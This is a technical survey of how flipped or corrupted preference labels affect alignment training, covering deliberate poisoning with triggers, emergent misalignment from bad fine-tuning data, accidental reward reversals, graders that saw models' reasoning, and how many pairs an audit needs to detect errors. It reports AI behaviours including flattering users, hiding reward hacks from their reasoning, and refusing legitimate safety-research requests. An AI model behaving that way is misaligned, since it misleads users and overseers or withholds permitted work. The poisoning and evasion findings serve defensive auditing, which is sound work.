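Older experiments on reinforcement learning from human feedback had already shown that a few per cent of bad pairs can change a model's behaviour while its reward model still appears to work well. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make LLaMA-7B write longer responses by flipping 5% of the harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF. They compared random flips with flips chosen to increase length while affecting safety as little as possible. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added new preference pairs instead of flipping labels. The added pairs favoured responses that praised or criticised a particular company, organisation or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees.

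| Corruption | Reward model's accuracy on clean pairs | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of labels flipped at random, PKU-SafeRLHF | 69.9% → 69.9% | harmful responses rose from 7.4% to 13.7% |
| 5% of labels flipped by choice, PKU-SafeRLHF | 69.9% → 69.0% | harmful responses rose from 7.4% to 9.9%, average length from 63 to 86 tokens |
| 4.6% extra pairs, HH-RLHF (helpfulness) | 71.8% → 71.8% | reward model's preference for planted responses over the original chosen ones rose from 22% to 88% |
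| 1% extra pairs, SHP | 72.6% → 72.7% | the same preference rose from 65% to 90% |

The first row is the most worrying for a developer concerned about accidents. The share of harmful responses almost doubled, while the reward model's accuracy moved by less than a tenth of a point. However, Wang and colleagues flipped labels only in pairs where the rejected response was longer than the chosen one, so even the "random" flips favored longer responses. The deliberately selected flips did less harm to safety because they were designed to. A version without that design raised the share of harmful responses to 16.7% and lowered the reward model's accuracy to 65.8%, a drop large enough to notice.

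Baumgärtner and colleagues found that the final language model picked up the planted opinion in 18 of 24 cases. They counted a case as a success if the model expressed the opinion increasingly often over three rounds of training and in at least 10% of its responses by the end. In ten of the 12 cases with a favourable opinion, the model ended up expressing it in response to almost every prompt. Unfavourable opinions were harder to plant. The extra pairs also supplied examples for supervised fine-tuning, so these results don't isolate the effect of the preference labels.

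One of Wang and colleagues' experiments suggests that concentrated flips can do harm outside the pairs they affect. They limited the flips to questions beginning with "How", which made up less than a quarter of the data. With random flips, the reward model's accuracy fell from 71.0% to 62.7% on those questions and stayed at about 70% on all others. Yet the language model's share of harmful responses rose on both kinds of question, from 1.9% to 9.7% on "How" questions and from 8.5% to 19.6% on the rest. The paper gives no measure of how much the results vary between training runs, so the size of the spillover is uncertain. Even so, in the worked example, correct labels on the other 95,000 pairs would not guarantee normal behaviour on other subjects.

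### How much choosing the flips adds

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) measured how much more effective it is to flip selected labels than random ones in DPO. They trained three 7-billion-parameter models on 42,537 pairs from HH-RLHF's harmlessness data. In some experiments, they added a trigger phrase to the prompt of every flipped pair, as the *PoisonBench* attacks did. In others, they only flipped the labels.

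With a trigger, flipping 212 selected labels, or 0.5% of the data, did about as much damage as flipping 4 to 5% at random. After five epochs, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's responses at 3.42 out of 5 with 0.5% selected flips, 2.26 with 0.5% random flips and 3.43 with 4% random flips. After two epochs, the selected flips were still less damaging than random flips on 4% of the data, with ratings of 2.09 and 2.45.

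Without a trigger, damage took far more flips. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip a selected 25% of the labels to do as much damage as flipping 50% at random, and they call this impractical in a real setting. However, their dataset contained only harmlessness pairs. If such pairs make up 5% of a mixed dataset, as in the worked example, a quarter of them is 1.25% of all labels and half is 2.5%. The same damage may therefore take only a small percentage of wrong labels in a general dataset, provided that the other pairs don't counteract it.

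The most influential pairs also depended on the model. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, while Llama 2 shared almost none with either. The dataset alone is therefore not enough to fully determine how important a pair is.

### Harmful examples with unequal effects

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found large differences in influence between training examples that were all harmful. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues fine-tuned models on wrong or unsafe advice, then asked them questions on other subjects. Such narrow training can make a model give harmful answers much more widely, which is called emergent misalignment. They used supervised fine-tuning, so the data had no preference pairs whose labels could be flipped.

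Paulo and colleagues used 5,900 examples of bad advice on each of three subjects: cars, careers and education. After training on all the career advice, OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. They then estimated how much each example had contributed and retrained the model on different selections, 12 times each.

One 5% subset of the harmful examples led to up to 60% misaligned answers, while another led to only 20%. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed the 45% rate of misaligned answers. Removing the 20% with the highest estimated influence lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest raised it to almost 55%. The examples that seemed least influential were still harmful, but they apparently diluted the effect of the others.

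An automatic safety classifier rated every example as harmful, and its confidence predicted the effects of filtering less well than the influence estimates did. The most influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but these traits explained only part of the difference. Influence rankings correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 between training runs of the same model, but between different models the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 on car advice and sometimes negative on the other two subjects.

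These results apply most directly to fine-tuning on the chosen responses before DPO. They are only an analogy for DPO itself, because the effect of a harmful chosen response may depend on the rejected response it was paired with.

### Do accidents come close to chosen flips?

The results for chosen flips describe a worst case and shouldn't serve as forecasts for accidental errors. Choosing the flips requires an adversary who knows the data and has some idea of the model. A software error may be concentrated, but it affects pairs regardless of their influence, and no accident is likely to hit the most damaging 0.5% of a dataset.

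Most of the advantage of targeting particular labels can come from concentrating the errors in one group. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments without a trigger, choosing which labels to flip halved the number of flips needed. In the worked example, confining the flips to harmlessness pairs reduced the number needed to erase the signal by a factor of 20, without any optimisation within that group. An error that reverses an entire data source has this larger advantage without anyone choosing which labels to flip.

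Accidental labelling errors can even create something like a trigger. Pairs from one source often share a format, a language or a set of standard instructions. If that source's labels are wrong, the model could learn to prefer worse responses whenever those features appear. This would limit the damage on other prompts, but the damage also wouldn't show up in any test that lacked those features.

Accidental reversals can also affect pairs that hardly matter. If a reversed source contains responses of nearly equal quality, the shifts in the gradient may be small or point in many directions, and they will largely cancel. That may be why reversing every label did so little damage in Geng and colleagues' experiment. A mistake that reverses 5% of the labels can therefore do much less or much more harm than 5% uniform noise, depending on what the model would have learned from those pairs.

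## Have real errors in alignment training been partial or complete?

Only one of the best-documented accidents in alignment training was a complete reversal, and the researchers noticed it once training had finished. The errors that ended up in released models were partial. This pattern probably partly reflects which accidents people find and publish. The recent partial cases involved written reasoning or user feedback rather than flipped preference labels, so they apply to label noise only by analogy.

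### A reward with its sign reversed

Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, report the complete reversal from an early experiment at OpenAI. They were training a language model to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way. Labellers picked the best of four continuations, and a reward model learned from their choices. Reinforcement learning then used the usual objective, the reward r minus a penalty for drift. With π for the model in training and ρ for the starting model, this was

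$$R = r - \beta \log\frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

A code reorganisation introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, R = r − β log(π/ρ). Reversing all of R would give −r + β log(π/ρ), which rewards the model for abandoning ordinary language, and Ziegler and colleagues note that a flipped reward usually produces incoherent text. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, β log(π/ρ). The penalty's two reversals presumably cancelled, leaving −r − β log(π/ρ), so training pushed the model towards the lowest r while keeping its writing fluent.

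The ideal solution to the correct objective gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρe^(r/β). The bug changes this to ρe^(−r/β). If two continuations start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 2β, correct training makes the better one about seven times as likely as the worse one, and the bug reverses that ratio.

The problem came from the code, which used the labellers' choices backwards, and not from the choices themselves. The instructions told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had ended. They suggest giving labellers a way to halt a run, like the cord Toyota's factory workers can pull to stop the production line.

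This reversal was obvious because the labellers strongly disliked one easily recognised kind of text. Reversing the reward for a subtler quality might do as little visible damage as Geng and colleagues' reversed labels did.

### Poor labels in the same project

The OpenAI project also had a partial problem, this time with its preference labels. Its labelling contractor, Scale AI, tested workers on questions whose answers trusted labellers had already agreed on. But the reward model was learning from labels as they arrived, so some of a poor worker's choices could have influenced it before the tests exposed them. Lapses in quality were often discovered only after a training run, sometimes well after. Ziegler and colleagues don't estimate how many labels were wrong.

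The researchers checked some of the labels afterwards. For summaries of Reddit posts, two labellers chose the same summary out of four 46% of the time, and two researchers did so 61% of the time. A labeller and a researcher agreed only 38% of the time. Labellers therefore seem to have agreed with one another more than with the researchers who wrote their instructions. A bias shared by the labellers would produce this gap, but the sample was small enough that chance could also explain it.

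One such bias may have been a preference for copied text. The model trained on 60,000 labels copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labellers could work faster by mainly checking for copying, and say that they themselves failed to detect and penalise this shortcut. Copying did improve accuracy, as 26 of the model's 30 Reddit summaries were accurate, compared with eight of 30 from a model trained only on example summaries.

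The reversed reward produced an obviously bad model, but the labellers' habits produced one with an excellent win rate. More comparisons by the same labellers would not have exposed the problem.

### Graders that could read the reasoning

Most of the recent accidents involve the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Developers read it for signs of cheating or harmful intentions. If training rewards or penalises the reasoning itself, a model may learn to make it look innocent without behaving any better, so several companies try to avoid using the reasoning to calculate rewards.

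Anthropic disclosed in its 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. In some cases, this code included preference models, which score responses much as a reward model does. The affected episodes all involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, or a small set of science and engineering tasks. Anthropic also trained two other models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, with this error in place.

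Anthropic does not know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. Replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not hurt its performance on maths problems, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the original wording did not carry hidden useful information. The test covered only maths, and it wouldn't show whether the model had learned to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning.

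*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes an earlier error of this kind in Opus 4.6 (CoT stands for chain of thought). That error exposed the model's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Anthropic noticed it but missed, at the time, the apparently much larger error in the same model. An older model, Claude Opus 4, also had its reasoning exposed, though the cause there seems to have been unclear priorities about whether to avoid this.

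OpenAI later found the same kind of error in its own training, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI built a system to detect such errors automatically, ran it on past training runs, and found that some graders (language models that score responses) had been able to read the model's reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI had used the affected grader on 1.5% of the model's attempts at tasks.

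OpenAI found no measurable harm. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a measure of how well the reasoning reveals a model's behaviour stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also retrained a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on that measure, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, researchers deliberately graded the reasoning, usually on more samples than the accident had affected, and the properties they tested did not change substantially.

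Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI, but pointed out that these averages could miss a rare and important change. If the model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only then, the error would change the grade in about 1.5 of every 100,000 attempts overall (the review gives a figure ten times too high). That is too few to move either measure, but frontier training runs are so large that the model might still learn to stop mentioning those goals. Redwood Research estimated a roughly 3% chance that the error had suppressed evidence of this kind.

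Google has more direct evidence of what training on the reasoning can do. It estimated the effect from a small existing training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

Reward hacking means earning reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Over the run, terms related to it became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with it became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run after Google stopped showing the grader the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so training on the reasoning probably caused the change.

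### A feedback signal that looked like an improvement

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One of these changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

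A small addition to the reward can change which response scores higher on some prompts and not on others. Suppose the new signal has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w. If the main signal scores an honest response d points above a flattering one, and users prefer the flattering one by u points, the combined reward favours flattery whenever wu > (1 − w)d. At w = 0.2, this happens when u is more than four times d. If the main signal scores the two responses almost equally, a very small weight is enough. Where both signals rank the responses the same way, the ranking doesn't change. OpenAI did not publish the actual weights or say what share of training the new signal affected.

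OpenAI's offline tests of the new model generally looked good, and so did its trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and chose to launch. The user trials were poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because their measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped to cause it.

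The update passed every formal test before release and began to reach users on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had revealed a serious behavioural fault, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### How far the analogy goes

A flipped label fully reverses the training signal from a preference pair, but a grader that can see a model's reasoning may give the same score it would have given otherwise. Anthropic's error, which exposed reasoning to the grader in 8% of episodes, is therefore not equivalent to flipping 8% of labels, and could have done much less damage. The GPT-4o update is closer to flipped labels because its new signal, user ratings, could change which of two responses earned more reward. But the ratings may have accurately recorded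 what users liked, in which case the mistake was to give them too much influence.

Anthropic's error was confined to three areas of work and OpenAI's to particular graders, so both look more like concentrated corruption than uniform noise. Redwood Research speculates that many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel, that each could make the mistake independently, and that nobody was responsible for checking all the tasks. A developer that combines preference data from several suppliers could easily have the same problem.

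Anthropic gives another example, in which its models refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. The company traced this to an imbalance between datasets meant to teach safe behaviour in agents, which made the models refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. Again, nobody had flipped a label, but a fault in part of the data affected a recognisable group of prompts.

### Which accidents become known?

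| Error | Share of training affected | How long it went unnoticed | What revealed it | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed reward, OpenAI, 2019 | all of one run | until the run ended | the finished model's output | wrote only sexually explicit text |
| Poor labels, same project | unknown | often until after training | checks on labellers | may have encouraged copying |
| Exposed reasoning, Anthropic | about 8% of episodes for Mythos Preview | at least three models | – | unknown |
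| Exposed reasoning, OpenAI | 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking | until after training | automated scan of past runs | none measured |
| User feedback, GPT-4o | undisclosed | three days after rollout began | public use | sycophancy |

Many complete reversals may have gone unrecorded, so these cases don't show that partial errors are several times as common. A researcher whose model produces gibberish will normally correct the sign, restart the run and have nothing to publish. Ziegler and colleagues wrote about their bug because it was remarkable, which it was only because a second sign error had kept the text fluent.

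Partial errors, by contrast, can be missing from the record because nobody found them. Before OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood Research had praised the company for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI found the error only when it built a tool to look for it. Finding one error also doesn't guarantee finding the next, as the two in Opus 4.6 show.

The number of known accidents of each kind is the number that occurred, multiplied by the share that developers find and the share of those that they publish. If developers find every complete reversal but publish only 1% of them, and find 10% of partial errors and publish half of those, then one published reversal and five published partial errors would imply about 100 of each. These percentages are invented, and others just as plausible would make either kind far more common than the other.

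Searches are also more likely to find errors that are easy to check. A developer can establish from the code and its inputs whether a grader sees a model's reasoning. A wrong preference label is harder to identify, especially since careful judges dispute many labels in ordinary datasets. Companies also choose which errors to disclose, and they have little reason to disclose a mislabelled dataset that never caused a public failure. The lack of a well-documented case in which a whole source of preference labels was reversed is therefore weak evidence that this doesn't happen.

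For released models, the errors that survive until release matter most. In the invented example, developers find all 100 complete reversals, presumably most of them before release, but miss 90 of the 100 partial errors. Partial errors are therefore the more realistic concern for users, even if complete reversals are just as common during development. The main exception is a reversal that changes the model too little for anyone to notice.

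Partial errors can also affect later models. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a later model could inherit a fault even after OpenAI has corrected the original code.

Many undetected partial errors may be harmless, since serious damage is easier to notice. But a lack of visible damage doesn't always mean an error was harmless. In Google's run, a developer who searched the reasoning for talk of reward hacking would have thought the model was improving.

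## How would a partial error show, and how much checking does it take?

A developer can expose a complete reversal by relabelling about six preference pairs. Partial errors are much harder to find this way, because a second judge already disputes many ordinary labels, so a few more disputes are hard to notice. Detecting that 10% of labels are flipped takes about 610 randomly chosen pairs, and detecting that 1% are flipped takes about 59,000. When the errors all fall on one kind of pair, six pairs can again be enough if the developer samples that kind separately.

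### Relabelling a random sample

In the simplest check, a trusted judge labels a random sample of pairs without seeing the existing labels, and the developer counts the disagreements. Suppose the judge normally disagrees with 25% of the labels, and an error then flips a share δ of all labels at random. Some of these flips turn disagreements into agreements, so the disagreement rate rises only to 0.25 + δ − 2(0.25)δ, or 0.25 + δ/2.

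A 10% flip therefore raises disagreement only from 25% to 30%. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the number of items N that an inspector must check to tell a rate p₁ from a known rate p₀:

$$N \ge \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real change.

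| Error | Where the sample comes from | Disagreement | Pairs to relabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every label flipped | whole dataset | 75% | 6 |
| 10% flipped at random | whole dataset | 30% | 610 |
| 1% flipped at random | whole dataset | 25.5% | 59,000 |
| One 5% slice fully reversed | whole dataset | 27.5% | 2,400 |
| One 5% slice fully reversed | that slice | 75% | 6 |

Finding random flips takes roughly 6/δ² pairs, so an error half as common takes four times as many. An exact calculation for six pairs gives nearly the same answer, even though the formula's bell-curve approximation is poor for so few pairs. A developer who raises the alarm when the judge disputes at least four of six labels will have a false alarm 4% of the time and catch a complete reversal 83% of the time.

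*Aligning to Illusions* mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. The bug was discovered only through manual inspection, months after the dataset's release. If new labels normally disagree with the originals on 25% of pairs, relabelling about 30 pairs would probably have exposed it.

### The baseline is never known exactly

All of these numbers hold only if the developer knows the baseline exactly. Yeh and colleagues' figure of 25% for HH-RLHF comes from only 160 pairs, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 32%. A sound dataset with a true baseline of 30% gives the same result as one with a baseline of 25% and 10% of its labels flipped, and relabelling more pairs can't distinguish the two.

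The developer could measure the baseline on an older batch of data known to be sound. Both rates are then uncertain, and detecting a 10% flip takes about 1,250 pairs from each batch. A figure from another dataset is a poor substitute because agreement between annotators varies from one dataset to another. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

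The choice of judge matters at least as much. *Aligning to Illusions* found that 50 online annotators agreed with HH-RLHF's labels only 56% of the time, compared with 63% agreement between the dataset's own researchers and annotators. If a judge already disagrees with a fraction b of the labels, randomly flipping a fraction δ of them changes disagreement by δ(1 − 2b), which is small when b is near one half. Detecting a 10% flip takes about 130 pairs when baseline disagreement is 10%, 2,700 when it is 37%, and 13,000 when it is 44%, as it was for the online annotators. With judges like them, detecting even a complete reversal would take about 130 pairs.

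The judge should also label the pairs from scratch instead of approving or rejecting the existing labels. The same 50 annotators first chose the better of two responses, then justified their choice on another page. In a fifth of the trials, that page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and many wrote reasons for preferring the rejected response. An auditor who sees the existing label first may be just as easy to mislead.

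AI judges can make the same mistake. When an experimenter wrongly told DeepSeek-R1 which response it had preferred, the model accepted the error 1.5% of the time if its earlier reasoning was still in the conversation, and 51.7% of the time if it had given a choice without reasoning.

### Sampling each kind of pair separately

Suppose an error reverses every label in one 5% slice of the data, as in the earlier 100,000-pair example. A random audit of about 2,400 pairs would probably detect the rise in overall disagreement, but couldn't distinguish this error from flipping 5% of all labels uniformly at random. Within the slice, however, disagreement rises from 25% to 75%.

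A developer who doesn't know where to look can sample every slice. Taking six pairs from each of 20 equal slices requires only 120 pairs, but each sound slice has a 4% risk of a false alarm, so at least one false alarm is more likely than not. Sampling 15 pairs per slice works better. If the developer flags any slice in which the judge disputes at least nine of the 15 labels, the risk of any false alarm across 20 sound slices is about 8%, and the developer will catch a reversed slice 94% of the time. This takes 300 pairs, an eighth as many as the random audit.

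Checking slices of the data separately reveals a partial error only if the error is concentrated in some of the slices. If one supplier reversed its labels but the developer slices the data by topic, every topic may contain a few reversed pairs and none will stand out. Recording each pair's supplier, annotator, file format and date helps because the developer can then slice by those too.

*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) applies a more elaborate version of this idea to image labels. Its method divides 50,000 images into 40 groups, according to each image's label and how far two other annotations support it, then updates its estimate of each group's error rate as the audit proceeds. It also gives a confidence sequence for the overall error rate, an interval that stays valid however often the auditor checks it, so the auditor can stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough.

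Reading examples can also reveal faults that a count of disagreements would miss. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) examined 20 legal cases from each of three slices of a dataset. In one slice, 19 of the 20 labels were right. In another, about 20% were wrong, often because of confusion over whose motion a court had granted or denied. In the third, five of the 20 summaries of the facts were invented from court forms that contained no facts, and four of those five had the positive label. A model could have learned to recognise the invented summaries instead of judging the cases.

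### Why held-out accuracy is a weak alarm

Preference accuracy on held-out pairs is easy to measure, but the held-out labels usually contain the same kinds of errors as the training labels. If a share ε of the held-out labels are wrong, a model that picks the better response with probability a agrees with a share ε + (1 − 2ε)a of them.

A model that is right 80% of the time scores 65% when 25% of the labels are flipped and 62% when 30% are. Harder prompts or closer pairs could easily cause the same three-point drop. The true drop may be a little larger, since the extra flips also make the model itself slightly worse.

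A complete reversal doesn't lower the score if it affects both the training and held-out labels. The model is then right 20% of the time instead of 80%, but the share of wrong held-out labels rises from 25% to 75%, so the formula gives 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.65, the same as before. The score holds up because the model has learned the same wrong preference that the held-out labels contain. A reversal confined to one slice of the data goes unnoticed for the same reason.

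Held-out labels that predate the error are much more useful, especially if the developer reports accuracy by slice. When the labels on 5% of the data are reversed, accuracy on that slice falls from 65% to 35%, but overall accuracy falls by only 1.5 points.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, flipping 10% of the training labels lowered pairwise accuracy by 0.9 points. Statistical tests could still detect the flips, but they required several models trained on each version of the labels. When at least 20% of the labels were flipped, comparison with a single model trained on clean labels was enough. A developer who suspects errors in the only available dataset has no such model to compare against.

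The reward model's own scores are no better as a warning of label errors. In the same paper, each reward model picked the response it scored highest from up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. When half of the training labels were flipped, a reward model trained on the original labels rated the chosen responses no better than random ones. Yet the corrupted model's scores for its choices kept rising as it chose from more responses, because the maximum of a larger set of scores tends to be higher.

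A labeller independent of the original source can at least measure the noise in the held-out set. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes such a check on a small classifier whose training and test labels came from the same generator. A model from a different family relabelled all 1,065 test items and agreed with 96.5% of the labels. Only 11% of the classifier's mistakes were on items where the two labellers disagreed, so label noise explained few of the mistakes, unless the two labellers shared many errors.

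A developer who has estimated the noise can also correct the accuracy score. In the legal dataset's slice with about 20% wrong labels, an observed accuracy of 70% implied a true accuracy of about 83%, since (0.70 − 0.20)/0.60 = 0.83. But 20 cases are too few to distinguish 10% noise from 30%, and the corrected accuracy would be 75% at 10% noise and 100% at 30%. The correction also assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions, which they weren't in this slice.

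### Would behaviour tests catch it?

Testing the trained model's behaviour avoids relying on held-out labels that may be wrong. However, two sets of experiments on mixtures of good and bad training data suggest that the result depends heavily on which prompts are used. Both used supervised fine-tuning, so neither measured the effect of flipped preference labels.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). One series of sets mixed secure with insecure code, and another mixed correct with subtly incorrect health advice. They gave the models 44 unrelated prompts, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was incorrect or 75% of the code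 was insecure.

Measurements of the model's internal activity showed the problem earlier. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", normally responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Its average activity on the 44 prompts rose substantially when just 5% of the code or health advice was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

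This was an easier search than a developer would normally face. Wang and colleagues picked out the feature by studying models they already knew to be misaligned. When they ranked features without using the misalignment prompts, the toxic persona was still among the 100 that had changed most, but someone would have had to examine that list and recognise that this feature mattered. They also compared models before and after brief fine-tuning on narrow data, and they point out that full training could change a model's internal features much more.

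These mixtures contained both good and bad answers to the same kind of request, somewhat like uniform noise, which spreads errors over all pairs. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to concentrated corruption in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. Fish dishes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data.

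Models trained on these mixtures gave no misaligned answers to eight general questions, but questions related to the training data did elicit some. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to one who was bored on a road trip. It also gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time to a question about making quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% of the time to one about guests for a seafood dinner party. Its TruthfulQA accuracy matched that of the original GPT-4o, whereas earlier models with broad misalignment scored only 47.4%.

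At these rates, a quick test can miss misaligned answers even with the right questions. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a tester needs about 70 answers if the rate is 4.3%, and more than 200 if it is 1.4%.

A mixture of insecure code and ordinary chat gave a much larger effect. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the general questions were misaligned. With only 20% insecure code, the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string. Dubiński and colleagues also found that the rate for some questions fell as the share of bad data rose, so a single test question can be misleading even about the direction of change.

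Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, found the same pattern in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They mixed 600 examples of bad advice on security, law or medicine with 5,400 harmless conversations, then tested the model with three kinds of prompt.

| Misaligned answers after training on 10% bad advice | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 2.1% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| General questions after a sentence that mentions the field | 11.5% | 16.9% | 22.0% |
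| New requests for advice in that field | 83.3% | 82.9% | 95.5% |

Accuracy on tinyMMLU, a 100-question version of MMLU, stayed between 61% and 69% in every reported run. Chance could largely explain that spread in so short a test. But anyone who asked the model for advice in the affected field would have noticed the problem within a few questions.

Further training can hide it more thoroughly. Mai and Kaczér added safe examples that included sentences about the users' situations, copied from the training prompts. This cut the rates in the middle row to between 2.0% and 4.1%, but the model still answered 83 to 93% of direct requests with bad advice.

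A good set of tests should vary the task users give the model as well as the subject. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained models on bad answers for one combination of subject and task at a time, choosing from three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment spread more readily to other subjects with the same task than to other tasks on the same subject. In a mixture where only the fish recipes are bad, the subject separates good examples from bad ones. Their training data contained no good answers, which may be why subject mattered less than it did in the mixtures.

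The closest evidence from preference data is *PoisonBench*, where swapped labels also did most of their damage on prompts similar to the corrupted ones.

However, bad behaviour on one subject doesn't prove that the labels were wrong. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on well-behaved examples made four models more misaligned in closely matched settings, but not considerably more misaligned on broad alignment benchmarks. Checking the labels in such data would reveal no errors.

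### Which hidden errors do harm?

When noise is uniform, the error rates that are hardest to detect also do the least harm. Detecting flips in 1% of labels takes 59,000 pairs, but those flips remove only 2% of the training signal. If an audit of 610 pairs finds nothing unusual and the baseline is right, the developer can be fairly confident that random flips have removed no more than a fifth of the signal.

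The same audit offers no such assurance about concentrated corruption. It would miss the reversal of a 5% slice about 70% of the time.

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of error. They trained Llama reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related pairs, after flipping either random labels or the labels on the pairs that most strongly favoured safe behaviour. They identified those pairs using 32 safety-related features found with a sparse autoencoder. The scores are accuracies on RewardBench, and the last column assumes a baseline of 25%.

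| Labels flipped | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B | Random pairs needed to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 | – |
| 5%, random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 | 2,400 |
| 0.5%, chosen | 83.1 | 89.1 | 86.9 | 90.8 | 236,000 |
| 5%, chosen | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 | 2,400 |

Flipping 0.5% of the labels lowered the smaller model's safety score by nine points and the larger model's by eight, while chat scores barely changed. If the baseline error rate is 25%, detecting the flips with a random audit would take more than twice as many pairs as the dataset contains. If it is 5%, which may be closer to the truth for clear-cut safety labels, the audit would take about 19,000 pairs.

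The random flips did lower both models' chat scores by about five points. The training data concerned safety, so the models probably had fewer pairs about ordinary conversation to learn from. The chosen flips are again a worst case, and Shi and colleagues tested only reward models, not language models trained with them.

Unintentional errors can also be more harmful than random ones. In the classifier experiment, the independent labeller chose the most easily confused alternative in 18 of its 33 disagreements on multiple-choice questions, about twice as often as expected by chance. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* estimates that wrong labels on 3.5% of the items would lower accuracy by 0.1 points if they were random, but by 1.3 points if they always swapped easily confused options.

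Labeling errors on close calls, where the two responses are almost equally good, are also hard for an audit to detect. If a judge disputes 45% of the labels on such pairs, reversing every label on those pairs raises disagreement only to 55%. Detecting that change takes about 200 pairs, even if the developer samples only close calls. In *Aligning to Illusions*, flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward margins nearly destroyed the signal in two reward models, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. This result is hard to explain, since one would expect errors on close calls to do little harm, and it needs replication.

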